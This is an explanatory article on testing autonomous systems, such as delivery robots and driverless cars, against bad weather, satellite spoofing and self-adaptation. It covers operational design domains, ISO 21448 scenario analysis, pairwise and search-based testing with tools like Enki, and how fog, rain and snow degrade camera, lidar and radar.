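# Testing autonomous systems against unforeseen attacks and bad weather, and keeping the tests valid as the systems adapt

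## What is being tested: autonomous systems, unforeseen conditions and self-adaptation

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, drones, warehouse robots and software that trades shares automatically. The term has no settled definition, but *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021), which reviewed 45 papers and questioned 13 practitioners, found broad agreement that such a system works unsupervised in an unstructured environment. Some of the practitioners held that a system must also develop its own behaviour to count as autonomous, while others thought fixed rules were enough. For testing, the broader definition, which includes systems with fixed rules, is safer because those systems can still injure someone.

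Testing a system means putting it, or a model of it, in a chosen situation and comparing what it does with what it should do. Engineers know fairly well what inputs ordinary office software will receive, and the program doesn't change until they release a new version. They can't safely assume either of these things about a machine that works outdoors, may be attacked and changes its own settings while it runs.

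### One delivery robot, one night

A small, hypothetical delivery robot carries groceries along pavements at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. It enters freezing fog, whose droplets turn to ice on its camera lens and the pavement. The robot then recognises a pedestrian from 3 metres away instead of 10, and its wheels slip.

A few streets on, somebody transmits false satellite signals, and the robot's calculated position shifts 40 metres sideways into the next road. Meanwhile, its software has detected the slipping wheels and retunes the speed controller, lowering the top speed to 0.8 metres per second, so the robot reaches the customer with different settings from the ones its makers tested.

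An autonomous vehicle repeats the same steps many times a second. Sensors produce measurements, and perception software turns these into an estimate of the surroundings (for example, a pedestrian 3 metres ahead, walking left). Decision software then picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts that choice into commands for the motors and brakes. An error in one step carries into the later ones, so if the perception software misses a pedestrian, the vehicle will not brake for them, even if its brakes are good.

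The sensors measure different things, so different conditions disturb them. A camera records a detailed image of light and colour across a grid of pixels, but software has to work out distance from geometry. Lidar sends out laser light and, in its most common form, times the reflection. A pulse returns from a wall 15 metres away after about 100 billionths of a second. Radar works similarly with radio waves, and it measures speed as well as distance and angle. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the faults that affect each sensor. Fog reduces contrast in camera images and scatters laser light, so that lidar returns fewer points from a shorter range, and ice on the lidar's window blocks the beam. Radar works fairly well in fog, though dirt or water on its cover weakens the signal, and reflective surroundings can produce false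 echoes that look like objects.

Satellite positioning depends on timing too. Each satellite's signal includes the time it was sent, and the receiver calculates its distance from the delay. It needs at least four satellites (European Space Agency, *How Galileo works infographic*, 2023). Three distances would be enough to fix its position if its clock were perfect, and the fourth lets it correct the clock. A timing error of one millionth of a second makes the calculated distance wrong by about 300 metres.

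Sensor degradation is a loss of quality in a sensor's output, and it can occur even when nothing inside the robot has broken. Possenti and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, covers worn or faulty parts, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but still performs inadequately, including those caused by fog.

### The limits that makers set

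Makers state the conditions in which they intend an autonomous system to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley for its clients, describes a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving that would require manufacturers to define the ODD by its geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

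The ODD differs from the operating context, which is the state of the system and its surroundings at a given time. The invented robot's ODD might allow any pavement in one named town, by day or night, with visibility above 50 metres. At midnight the operating context is within those limits, but half an hour later the fog has reduced visibility below 50 metres. The visibility limit protects people only if the robot can detect when conditions fall below it, and an iced-over camera measures visibility poorly.

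Advertising describes operating conditions less precisely than an ODD does. In February 2026 a Coco Robotics robot struggled to climb a kerb in a flooded West Hollywood street, then backed up and reached the pavement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A delivery robot battles the elements in West Hollywood* (2026). The company's website described the robot as "weather proof", but a tester can do little with that phrase until somebody specifies a depth of water.

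### Weather and attackers

Freezing fog is natural adversity, while the false satellite signal is deliberate adversity, which someone creates to make the system misbehave. Both kinds can affect the same sensor. ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) distinguishes jamming, in which a stronger signal drowns out the real one, from spoofing, in which a fake signal misleads the receiver. It adds that charged particles high in the atmosphere can disrupt or delay the same signals without human involvement. Malicious interference is common. ESA counts more than 10,000 ships affected in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the previous quarter.

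Safety engineers and security engineers have traditionally drawn different diagrams for these two kinds of trouble. A fault tree starts from a hazard and works down to events that happen at random. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, give the example of a drone that crashes into a person. In their illustration a damaged rotor causes the crash with probability 0.7, a miscalculation with 0.2 and lost control messages with 0.5. Any one of the three is enough. If they are independent, the chance that none of them occurs is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12, which leaves a crash probability of 0.88. (The numbers are there to show the method. Nobody would fly such a drone.)

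An attack tree instead starts from an adversary's goal and works down to the steps that achieve it. Pekaric and colleagues join the two diagrams. Messages can get lost because of a poor connection or because an attacker overloads the receiving computer, so they place the attack tree under "messages get lost".

The joined tree shows clearly that one hazard can have both kinds of cause, but its calculations are less reliable for attacks. Multiplying probabilities assumes that the events are independent, which is roughly true of a cracked rotor and a software error. Unlike weather, an attacker can choose when to act, such as when the drone is over a crowd or fog has already obscured its camera, and can respond to defences. Fitting a heater to keep the lens clear does not make fog more likely to affect the lidar, but an attacker whose first attempt fails may well try another route.

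A tester can look up how many hours of freezing fog a town has in a year and weight that condition accordingly. Past frequency is a much weaker guide to attacks. A robot that fails one weather test in 1,000 will meet that condition only by chance, whereas a capable attacker will look for the one attack the robot can't withstand.

The hardest attacks to prepare for exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* distinguishes the flaw from the exploit (the method of using it) and from the attack itself. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* defines the attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware (the software built into a device) or other software. A flaw stops being a zero-day once it is public, but machines that haven't been fixed remain exposed.

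Spoofing is an old and well-documented technique, so the attack on the delivery robot would be a zero-day attack only if it also used an undiscovered flaw, such as one in how the robot weighs satellite position against its other sensors. The toolchain of Pekaric and colleagues uses public vulnerability databases and a score for how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure. Undisclosed flaws have no score, so the toolchain can't use these scores to give the probability of a zero-day attack.

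### How a system changes itself

A self-adaptive system changes its own settings, structure or learned behaviour while in use. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes the purpose as handling changes that are "hard or impossible to deal with before runtime", meaning before the system is running. Weyns's *Software Engineering of Self-Adaptive Systems* divides such a system into a managed system and a managing system. The managed system does the job, here driving and delivering. The managing system monitors the managed system and its surroundings, and adjusts the managed system when it is failing to meet its goals.

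The managing system usually runs a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four read from and write to a shared store of knowledge, and engineers abbreviate the design to MAPE-K. The robot's change of speed is an example of this loop.

In the monitor step, the software compares wheel rotation with actual movement and estimates that braking has weakened from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second squared. It records this figure in the shared knowledge, which already contains the goal that the robot must be able to stop within the distance at which it recognises a pedestrian.

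The analyse step checks whether the robot can meet that goal. Its stopping distance is v·t + v²/(2a), where v is speed, t is reaction time (assumed to be half a second) and a is deceleration under braking. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 metres to stop on dry ground and 0.75 + 3.75 = 4.5 metres on ice. It recognises pedestrians from only 3 metres away, so it cannot meet the goal on ice at this speed.

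The plan step selects a new speed limit of 0.8 metres per second, at which the robot stops in just under 1.5 metres, even on ice. The execute step writes this limit into the controller, and the loop starts again.

This adaptation changes a parameter, a single number. A system can also change its structure. In an example Weyns takes from earlier work, a managing system monitors a group of web servers and, when responses become too slow, adds a server or moves a customer's connection to another group. The robot could likewise switch from its camera-based pedestrian detector to one that uses radar. Engineers call each arrangement of components and settings a configuration.

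Learned weights, the numbers that training sets inside a neural network, can also change if the system keeps learning in use. A new speed limit is easy to read and reason about, but a network may hold millions of weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which behaviour has changed. An operator might also change the system's goals, for example by telling the robot to put getting off the road ahead of arriving on time. Weyns notes that a new goal may require changes to the managing system itself.

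The loop gives testers more to check, including its measurements and the timing of its changes. A falsified position can lead the loop to make a plan that would be sensible only on a street the system is not on. Weyns observes that a safe change must not interfere with the system's regular activity. A robot should not, for example, swap its pedestrian detector in the middle of an emergency stop.

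Where the loop sits in the software also affects how easy it is to test. The textbook design keeps the managing system separate, so engineers can develop and verify it by itself. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes a small ground robot whose processor is not powerful enough for that design. The robot instead runs the loop inside its ordinary control cycle, which saves time and computing power but loses the separation.

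### What a test consists of

A test case specifies an input or situation, the conditions under which it may be run, and the expected result. For example, a test case for the delivery robot could specify that a dummy pedestrian steps out 3 metres ahead (the situation) while the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second on dry, level pavement (the conditions), and that the robot stops before it touches the dummy (the expected result). A test suite is a collection of test cases.

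The test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed result is correct. In this case, a sensor on the dummy is enough. Other behaviour is harder to judge. If the robot detours through an unlit park because its position estimate seemed unreliable, two competent engineers may disagree about whether that was correct. Song and colleagues list the choice of oracle among the field's open questions.

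A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change, to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The practice developed around changes that engineers make at a known time, whereas the robot changed its own speed limit after midnight with no engineer present.

Tests also differ in how much of the real world they include. In a simulation test, a computer calculates the surroundings, and often the robot's body as well, so engineers can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without hurting anyone. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that Nvidia's software lets Coco's newest robot practise in a digital replica of a city before it meets people on the pavement. A field test puts the actual machine into actual surroundings, perhaps first on a closed track and then among the public. In mixed tests, real electronics or a whole real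 vehicle respond to a simulated scene. Simulation is cheap and repeatable, but it includes only the effects that somebody modelled. Field tests also expose the machine to effects nobody modelled, but only those present on the day, so they may miss conditions such as freezing fog.

In 2021, Song and colleagues found no settled standards for testing autonomous systems. That has begun to change for road vehicles. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The proposal put to the vote requires virtual, track and real-world testing, as well as monitoring after vehicles enter service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

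### Two difficulties

Autonomous systems are monitored after deployment partly because they can change after testing. Song and colleagues observe that the same input can lead to different results once a system learns in use. Even without learning, if the managing system can switch each of ten components on or off, the robot has 1,024 possible configurations, and passing a test suite in one of them is not direct evidence about the other 1,023. Only some tests remain valid when the system changes.

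The other difficulty is that nobody can list every condition beforehand, even for a robot that never changes. If testers describe the surroundings by ten factors, such as temperature, visibility and slope, with five levels each, there are 9,765,625 combinations, which would take more than 18 years to test at one minute each. Song and colleagues note that long test drives are too expensive at the distances needed and can still miss rare errors.

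These combinations include only factors that somebody thought to write down. Walking through New York after a blizzard, Jones saw heaps of unshovelled snow across the walking paths. Coco had equipped its robots for snow and ice, but Jones remarked that they would need legs to climb the heaps. A list that included "snow" could easily have left out these heaps, which depend as much on neighbours who do not shovel as on the weather. ISO 21448 classes such cases as unknown hazardous conditions, and a tester's first job is to identify some of them.

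## Finding conditions that nobody listed at design time

A test team usually starts with a list of scenarios, each a short sequence of events in particular surroundings, such as the delivery robot meeting a pedestrian on an icy pavement. To find missing scenarios, the team can sort the ones it has by how well it understands them, work through a checklist of common sources of trouble, and then have a program search for combinations that nobody would think to try.

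### Sorting scenarios by knowledge and danger

The usual sorting scheme comes from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the standard numbered ISO 21448. It divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the delivery robot, the four groups might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light rain on a level pavement | Freezing fog that cuts recognition of pedestrians to 3 metres |
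| Unknown | A brass band, which the robot would pass safely | A heap of snow that hides a child until the last metre |

Most of the effort goes into the unknown and hazardous group, called Area 3 in a draft of the ISO standard. *What is SOTIF*, a guide to the standard from the software vendor Ansys, gives priority to converting these scenarios from unknown to known. Identifying a scenario doesn't make anyone safer by itself, but the team can then fix the robot or narrow its ODD.

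ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* says a manufacturer has to demonstrate that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that its likelihood of meeting further unknown, unsafe ones is sufficiently low. Tests of listed scenarios can support the first claim, but the second requires the team to count how often something new turns up.

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots drives for 10,000 hours without meeting a new hazardous scenario. If such scenarios arrive at random at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of meeting none in that time is e^(−10,000r). This chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.0003, so the team could claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about one new scenario every 3,300 hours.

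The assumption that new conditions appear at a steady rate is weak. Adee, in a thesis on highly automated vehicles, describes their surroundings as an "open context", an intricate environment that changes continually. Hours driven in June therefore don't support claims about driving in January.

To find new scenarios, the team looks for triggering conditions. ASAM describes these as specific conditions in a driving scenario that start a system reaction which may lead to a hazardous event. Fog is a triggering condition for the delivery robot because its pedestrian detector depends on contrast. The team therefore looks for both a weakness in the system and an outside condition that exposes it.

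The standard has separate headings for analysing planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. Using these headings, a team might ask what low sun does to the camera, what wet leaves do to the wheels, where the planner makes the robot wait when a crowd blocks the pavement, and what happens when a child sits on the lid. ISO also says that a vehicle with no faults can behave hazardously because its decisions differ from what people expect. For example, a robot that stops suddenly for a pigeon may surprise the cyclist behind it.

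The standard does not cover cybersecurity threats, so a team that follows it exactly will leave the false satellite signal off its grid. The team can still sort attacks in the same way, but it will need another source for its list of them.

### Using a taxonomy as a checklist

The conditions a team thinks of in a meeting depend on who is there. A taxonomy, or classified list, of things that have caused trouble elsewhere reduces that dependence. *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng, 2012) collects 26 sources of uncertainty from published work on systems that reconfigure themselves. Eight arise in the requirements, eight in the design and ten while the system runs. Uncertainty here means incomplete or inconsistent knowledge, because of which the system cannot determine which of two or more possible states is true.

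One example of a missing requirement involves a car with several automated functions. The cruise control is required to switch off and alert the driver if it can't keep a safe distance, but no requirement covers whether the lane-keeping function should then continue or switch off too. Road testing can't settle which behaviour is correct, because nobody has decided what the car should do.

A tester can take the entries one at a time and ask how each could occur in the system at hand. For the delivery robot, five of them might produce the following tests:

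| Source of uncertainty | How it could affect the robot | Test to add |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecision | The thermometer reads whole degrees, so 0.4 °C and −0.4 °C both appear as 0 | Wet pavement just above and just below freezing |
| Inconsistency | Satellite position and wheel measurements disagree | A disagreement that grows slowly to 40 metres |
| Incomplete information | No sensor measures grip until the wheels slip | Ice that begins halfway down a slope |
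| Effector (an adaptation that changes the surroundings unexpectedly) | The robot slows down, and pedestrians step into the road to pass it | A slow robot on a narrow, busy pavement |
| Missing requirement | No rule covers a camera failure during a delivery | Camera failure in the middle of a road crossing |

The effector entry is easy to overlook. The robot was right to slow down on ice because of its stopping distance, but this adaptation could create a new danger for other people.

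None of the checklist's 26 entries is an attacker, but several describe what a robot would detect during an attack. For example, a false satellite signal shows up as an inconsistency between sensors. A tester can therefore use the checklist to find the effects of an attack. The checklist offers little help with an attacker's timing or persistence.

Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, checked a list of this kind against real crashes. They drew up 15 classes of adversarial elements, including animals, software and flying objects, using a database of crashes involving autonomous vehicles, news stories and their own experience. They then tried to classify 116 further crash reports from California, and in 114 of them the main contributing element fitted one of the classes. In the other two, someone had opened the door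 of a parked car into the vehicle's path, which none of the classes covered.

A success rate of 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because classes broad enough to leave few gaps give little guidance on what to simulate. The class "traffic agent", which broadly means other vehicles in traffic, accounted for 72 of the 116 crashes. A tester who reads "traffic agent" on a checklist still has to work out which vehicle does what, and when.

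### Why testers cannot try every combination

Saffary and colleagues found more than one possible contributing factor in 101 of the 116 crashes. Testing fog and ice separately would miss anything that happens only when both are present.

Suppose the checklist gives the robot's testers 6 types of weather, 5 intensities, 4 light levels, 5 sensor faults, 4 road states and 10 types of attack. These make 24,000 combinations. Testing each one for a minute would take almost 17 days without a break, and the team would have to repeat the tests for every street layout and every configuration of the robot.

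In pairwise testing, a common shortcut, testers choose combinations so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. They must test heavy snow with each of the ten attacks, for example, but not with each attack at every light level. The suite needs at least 60 tests, because there are 10 × 6 = 60 pairs of attack and weather and each test covers only one. A well-chosen suite can come close to that minimum, which cuts the testing time from 17 days to about an hour.

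Testing every pair of conditions is not always enough. For example, the robot might cope with fog on an icy pavement by slowing down. But if a false satellite signal places it on a street that its map marks as heated, it keeps its speed and can't stop in time. This failure needs a particular combination of weather type, road state and attack. There are 240 such triples, and 60 tests can include at most 60 of them. Covering every triple across all six factors would take at least 300 tests.

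*X-PLORE* (Cheng and McKinley, 2020), a report on research for the US Air Force, cites studies of a similar problem within software. In complex systems, many unwanted interactions between features appear only when three or more features are involved. The studies concern software features such as braking, not weather, but they are a reason to distrust a test suite that combines no more than two conditions at a time.

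Fixed levels also leave gaps between them. A robot might pass at 50 and at 20 metres of visibility but fail at 35, where the managing system switches back and forth between two pedestrian detectors. However the testers combine the six factors, the suite also leaves out conditions that aren't among them, such as an opened car door.

### Searching for unusual behaviour

Automated search replaces the fixed grid with a program that uses earlier results to choose each new condition. Cheng and McKinley describe its target as "unlikely-but-possible" situations. Such programs often imitate evolution by keeping the most promising conditions, mixing their features and making small random changes.

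Novelty search is a version that rewards a condition for producing behaviour unlike anything seen so far. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, built a tool called Enki that works this way. Its main use was testing neural networks that interpret camera images. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Encode the condition.** The program represents each condition as a row of numbers between 0 and 1. For a raindrop on the lens, these give its horizontal and vertical position, its radius and its blur. The first batch is random.
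2. **Simulate it.** The program adds the drop to a sample of clear photographs and runs the network on them.
3. **Describe the behaviour.** A second row of numbers, called a vector, records how the network responded. Langford included its performance on each category of object and which of its artificial neurons became active.
4. **Score the novelty.** The program measures the distance from this vector to its nearest neighbours in an archive of earlier results and takes the average. Langford used the three nearest.
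5. **Keep and vary.** Conditions with high scores enter the archive, which discards its least distinctive members when full. The program recombines and alters the successful conditions to make the next batch, then returns to step 2.

For example, suppose we describe the delivery robot's behaviour by how far it overshoots its stopping point and how far it drifts sideways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The archive holds (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2), all from light fog. Denser fog produces (0.2, 0.2), which lies 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10 away from the stored results, so its novelty score is the mean, 0.11. Fog lit from behind by a street lamp produces (0.2, 0.9) and scores 0.77.

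The program keeps the street lamp. A search aimed only at overshooting would rate the two fogs equally, since both produce an overshoot of 0.2, and could easily discard the one in which the robot drifts almost into the road.

The distance measures differences in behaviour, so two raindrops that look nearly identical can both enter the archive if the network reacts differently to them. In one of Langford's runs, the drops were scattered across the image at first. After 30 generations (rounds of selection and change), the archive was mostly large drops near the centre, because these produced the widest range of results.

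Langford compared Enki with random selection on two networks trained without any of the simulated conditions. One sorts small pictures into ten categories, such as deer and aeroplanes, and normally gets 91% right. The other normally locates 88% of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in street scenes. Each search ran for 50 generations of ten conditions, and Langford repeated each comparison at least ten times.

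With simulated raindrops, the conditions Enki chose reduced the image classifier's accuracy by about 18 percentage points more than random ones did, and the street-scene network's detection rate by about 7 points more. For brightness changes, the difference was 53 points for the classifier and 6 for the street-scene network. Random selection mostly produced easy images, so a team relying on it would have overestimated how robust both networks were.

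Langford's brightness scale ran down to a black image, which no network can classify, so nearly black images probably account for part of the 53-point gap. Before reporting a flaw, a tester has to check that the condition can occur within the ODD. Images from an unlit park at midnight may well qualify, unlike those taken with the lens cap on.

### Searching for failures and hardening the system

Other searches look for failures directly. The program scores each condition by how close it brings the system to violating a requirement, then keeps and varies those that bring it closest. The score can come from a utility function, a formula that rates from 0 to 1 how well the system meets a requirement. If the robot must stop within 3 metres, stopping after 2.9 metres passes but scores lower than stopping after 1 metre, and the program uses such differences to choose which conditions to vary.

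*Automatically Hardening a Self-adaptive System Against Uncertainty* (Fredericks, 2016) describes a program, Ragnarok, that searches for environmental conditions in which a self-adaptive system violates its requirements. A second program, Valkyrie, then searches for configurations that meet the requirements better in those conditions. Fredericks applied both to an industrial remote data mirroring system, which copies data to other sites for safekeeping and can reconfigure itself when messages arrive late, network links fail or sensors give noisy readings.

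Hardening means changing a system before release so that it withstands the conditions found. For the delivery robot, a program like Ragnarok might find that fog and ice together make the robot fail its stopping requirement at 1.5 metres per second. A program like Valkyrie would then try other speed limits and detectors, and the makers could install the best configuration in advance. The robot's managing system would then not have to work out a response when fog and ice occurred together.

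A search for failures is efficient when its score falls as the system gets closer to failing. DeepTest, another tool in Langford's comparison, looks for images that activate many neurons, assuming these will be difficult for the network. Langford found that harder images activated fewer neurons for brightness and contrast, and found no strong relationship for raindrops. Enki's images were harder than DeepTest's in every comparison, though only by about 1 point when the street-scene network was tested on all the conditions at once.

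Sometimes a search has no useful score to guide it. Cheng and McKinley describe a search for situations that would expose gaps in a vehicle's requirements. Evolutionary search alone found none in the time allowed, because almost every situation scored as equally harmless until the program hit exactly the right one. Symbolic analysis, which works through the requirements as logical formulas instead of trying out values, found an example. Feeding such examples into the evolutionary search at intervals worked best and produced a whole set of them. This approach needs requirements precise enough to treat as formulas, and "recognise pedestrians in fog" is hard to write that way.

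When little is known about a system's weaknesses, it makes sense to start with novelty search and then search for failures around each weak spot. Langford suggests much the same combination. Searching for failures first risks finding many variations on the first failure and missing a different one.

How much hardening helps depends on the conditions used for it. Langford tested this on the throttle controller of EvoRally, a simulated one-fifth-scale truck that has to follow a changing target speed for 60 seconds. Error was measured as the average squared difference between the actual and target speeds. With its original settings, the controller had an average error of 2.43 on 1,250 speed patterns from Enki, compared with 1.05 on 1,250 random patterns.

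Langford then retuned the controller on a single speed pattern, which cut its error on that pattern by 97%, from 0.528 to 0.018. On 2,489 patterns that Enki had found, the new settings cut the error by only 16%, from 2.672 to 2.250, so a test on the tuning pattern alone would have greatly overstated the improvement. Including five of Enki's most unusual patterns in the tuning lowered the error on the 2,489 patterns to 2.148.

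The further gain from Enki's patterns was small, about 5%, and Langford calls the results preliminary because the experiment needs repeating. Tuning may not remove some of the remaining error, since the truck had trouble following a falling target speed without brakes. Enki chose those 2,489 patterns for their effect on the original settings, so the comparison may miss weaknesses that only the new settings have. To find these, the team has to search again after hardening, and Langford's design lets them alternate between searching and hardening.

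To make both image networks more robust, Langford retrained them on pictures, about half of which had one of Enki's conditions applied. The retrained networks' predictions changed less than the original networks' did under altered brightness, altered contrast and raindrops. The improvement was larger than when the conditions were chosen at random.

### What the simulator leaves out

The main objection to automated search is that it can only find conditions its simulator can produce. Langford accepts this objection. Enki, for example, will not explore snow unless somebody supplies a function that produces it.

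Enki simplifies even the conditions it includes. Its raindrops are round and stay where they land, but real ones also run down the glass and bend light from outside the camera's view, so a network that handles every simulated drop could still fail on a streak of water.

The objection is decisive for factors that nobody has programmed. It is weaker for combinations, because a search can discover new combinations of familiar factors. Most of the crashes that Saffary and colleagues examined involved several factors at once, and nearly all the main factors were already on their list, so finding combinations is a large part of the job.

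Data from vehicles in use can supply some of the missing factors. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on what to observe after release and how to evaluate and resolve the issues that come up. After the two crashes with opened doors, Saffary and colleagues proposed widening "traffic agents" to include parked vehicles and attached parts such as doors and trailers. A simulation team could then add a door that opens at varying distances and speeds. If the delivery robot's testers gave the door three states, their 24,000 combinations would become 72,000. The pairwise minimum would stay at 60, because attack and weather would still be the two factors with the most values.

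However, this repair relies on crash reports, so it comes only after someone has crashed. Saffary and colleagues similarly criticize lists built purely from data for leaving out what could happen but hasn't yet. Recording near misses, such as emergency stops and interventions by a remote operator, would reveal some conditions before anyone gets hurt. But the records contain only what the sensors measured, and a robot with ice on its lens may log a pavement as empty when someone is on it.

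Field data is even less useful for finding unforeseen attacks than for finding unforeseen weather. There is no record of a zero-day attack until someone uses it, and a careful attacker may leave no record even then.

Physical tests can show whether a simulated weakness is real. Langford suggests photographing scenes through actual water drops, with the sizes and positions that the search found. Enki's archive held 50 conditions, so a tester with a camera and a pipette could try them all in an afternoon.

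## Testing perception in fog, rain, snow and glare

Fog, rain, snow and glare are known conditions for almost any machine that works outdoors, but testers usually don't know how dense the fog or how heavy the rain has to be before perception fails. The threshold differs from sensor to sensor, and the measured value also depends on how the tester produced the weather.

### What weather does to each sensor

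Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter other light into it. Simulation software often combines the two effects with Koschmieder's law, I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where J is a pixel's brightness in clear air, t is the share of the object's light that gets through, A is the brightness of the fog, and I is the resulting brightness. For example, if a dark coat has a brightness of 40, the wall behind it 200 and the fog 180, and half the light gets through, the coat appears at 110 and the wall at 190. The fog has halved the difference between them, from 160 to 80.

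Rain and snow also land on the camera lens. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) describes how a single drop can distort or block an image, and how snow melts into slush on the lens and may freeze again as an opaque layer. Snow on the road hides lane markings even when the lens is clean. Strong light can wash out nearly the whole image, and reflections from shiny surfaces can look like real objects.

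In bad weather, lidar loses real returns and records false ones. Droplets weaken the pulse in both directions and reflect some of it early, so the lidar may record an object a metre or two away where there is only fog. Snow whirled up by a vehicle can leave gaps in the data ahead of it and behind it. Water on the lidar's window also weakens the signal. According to tests that Zhang and colleagues cite, small drops can reduce the signal by about half, while a drop half as wide as the opening reduces it by about a quarter.

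Radar copes best with fog. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) left the radar data unaltered when they simulated fog, because a common car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres and fog droplets are at least a hundred times smaller. Rain weakens radar more. Zhang and colleagues give losses of about 10 decibels per kilometre for this radar in rain of 25 millimetres per hour, and about 35 for lidar in similarly poor visibility. For an object 100 metres away, the round trip would leave about 63% of the radar signal and 20% of the laser light. However, radar gives only a coarse outline of an object, and a pedestrian's weak echo can get lost among echoes from heavy rain, so a delivery robot that switches from its camera to radar can still miss a pedestrian.

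Zhang and colleagues grade these effects from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false detections or complete failure). Grade 3 means errors up to 30% of the time, and grade 4 means 30% to 50%.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain (over 25 mm per hour) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fog (visibility under 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Snow | 2 to 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt on the sensor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

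The grades are rough, since a single figure for fog covers visibilities of both 400 metres and 10 metres. But they show why testing in one kind of bad weather can't replace testing in the others, because the camera does worst in glare and the lidar does worst in snow among the conditions in the table.

### How much laser light comes back through fog

Meteorologists measure visibility by the meteorological optical range. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of guidance from the World Meteorological Organization, defines this as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. In uniform fog the beam weakens exponentially, so if this range is V, the share of light that remains after a distance x is 0.05^(x/V).

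Light from an object crosses the fog once to reach a camera, but a lidar pulse crosses it twice, out and back. For an object at distance R in fog with visibility V, the share of the pulse that gets through the fog is therefore 0.05^(2R/V). This is 0.25% when the distance equals the visibility and 5% at half that distance.

Suppose the delivery robot is in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. Its lidar receives 0.25% of the clear-air signal from a pedestrian 50 metres away, 5% from one at 25 metres and about 30% from one at 10 metres. Its camera keeps about 55% of the contrast at 10 metres. If the robot recognises a pedestrian only within 3 metres, the fog in the air is probably not the main cause, and a tester should look for ice on the lens.

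This calculation assumes that fog dims laser light and visible light equally. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) cites laboratory measurements that support this assumption for wavelengths between 600 and 1,500 nanometres when visibility is below 500 metres. The four lidars tested in the paper work at 905 nanometres, which is within that range, but some newer lidars use 1,550, which is outside it. WMO advises more care in rain and snow, where visibility is a less dependable guide to how much light gets through. The calculation also leaves out false returns from the fog and the ordinary weakening of an echo with distance, so it compares fog with clear air at the same distance and doesn't give a detection range.

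Bijelic and colleagues had a person walk away from four lidars in a fog chamber, carrying a panel that reflects 90% of light. When visibility was below 40 metres, the lidars stopped detecting the panel well before it was 25 metres away, the distance at which the formula gives 2.4% of the clear-air signal. The panel was wet, which may have helped it reflect light back, and a dark coat would reflect much less.

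A range of 20 metres would be enough for the delivery robot, which needs 4.5 metres to stop on ice, but not for a car at 80 kilometres per hour. With the same half-second reaction time and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 46 metres to stop on a dry road.

### Four ways to produce bad weather

A test team can wait for real weather, make artificial fog and rain, alter clear recordings with software, or simulate the whole scene.

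| Method | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in real weather | High, with much waiting | Almost none | Highest |
| Fog chamber or artificial rain | High to build or hire | Good, but the intensity needs checking | Real sensors and water in a small space |
| Software added to clear recordings | Low | Exact | Real scenes with modelled weather |
| Full simulation | Low per run, after a large initial effort | Exact, including traffic | Everything is modelled |

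Real weather never repeats exactly. Panwar and colleagues note that fog arrives with changes in light and traffic, so a tester who compares a foggy day with a clear one can't tell which change made the system miss a car. Operators also tend to avoid the conditions that testers need. According to Zhang and colleagues, the University of Michigan's Mcity shuttle stopped running whenever its windscreen wipers had to work continuously, so its ordinary service would have supplied little data on heavy rain.

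In a fog chamber, a team can lower visibility step by step while keeping the scene the same. Bijelic and colleagues used a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, that is 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019). It produces fog with either small or large droplets. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes filling the chamber with fog until visibility is 10 metres, then recording continuously as the fog clears. In one run of about ten minutes, visibility rose to more than 300 metres, so the sensors recorded the same targets across the whole range of fog densities.

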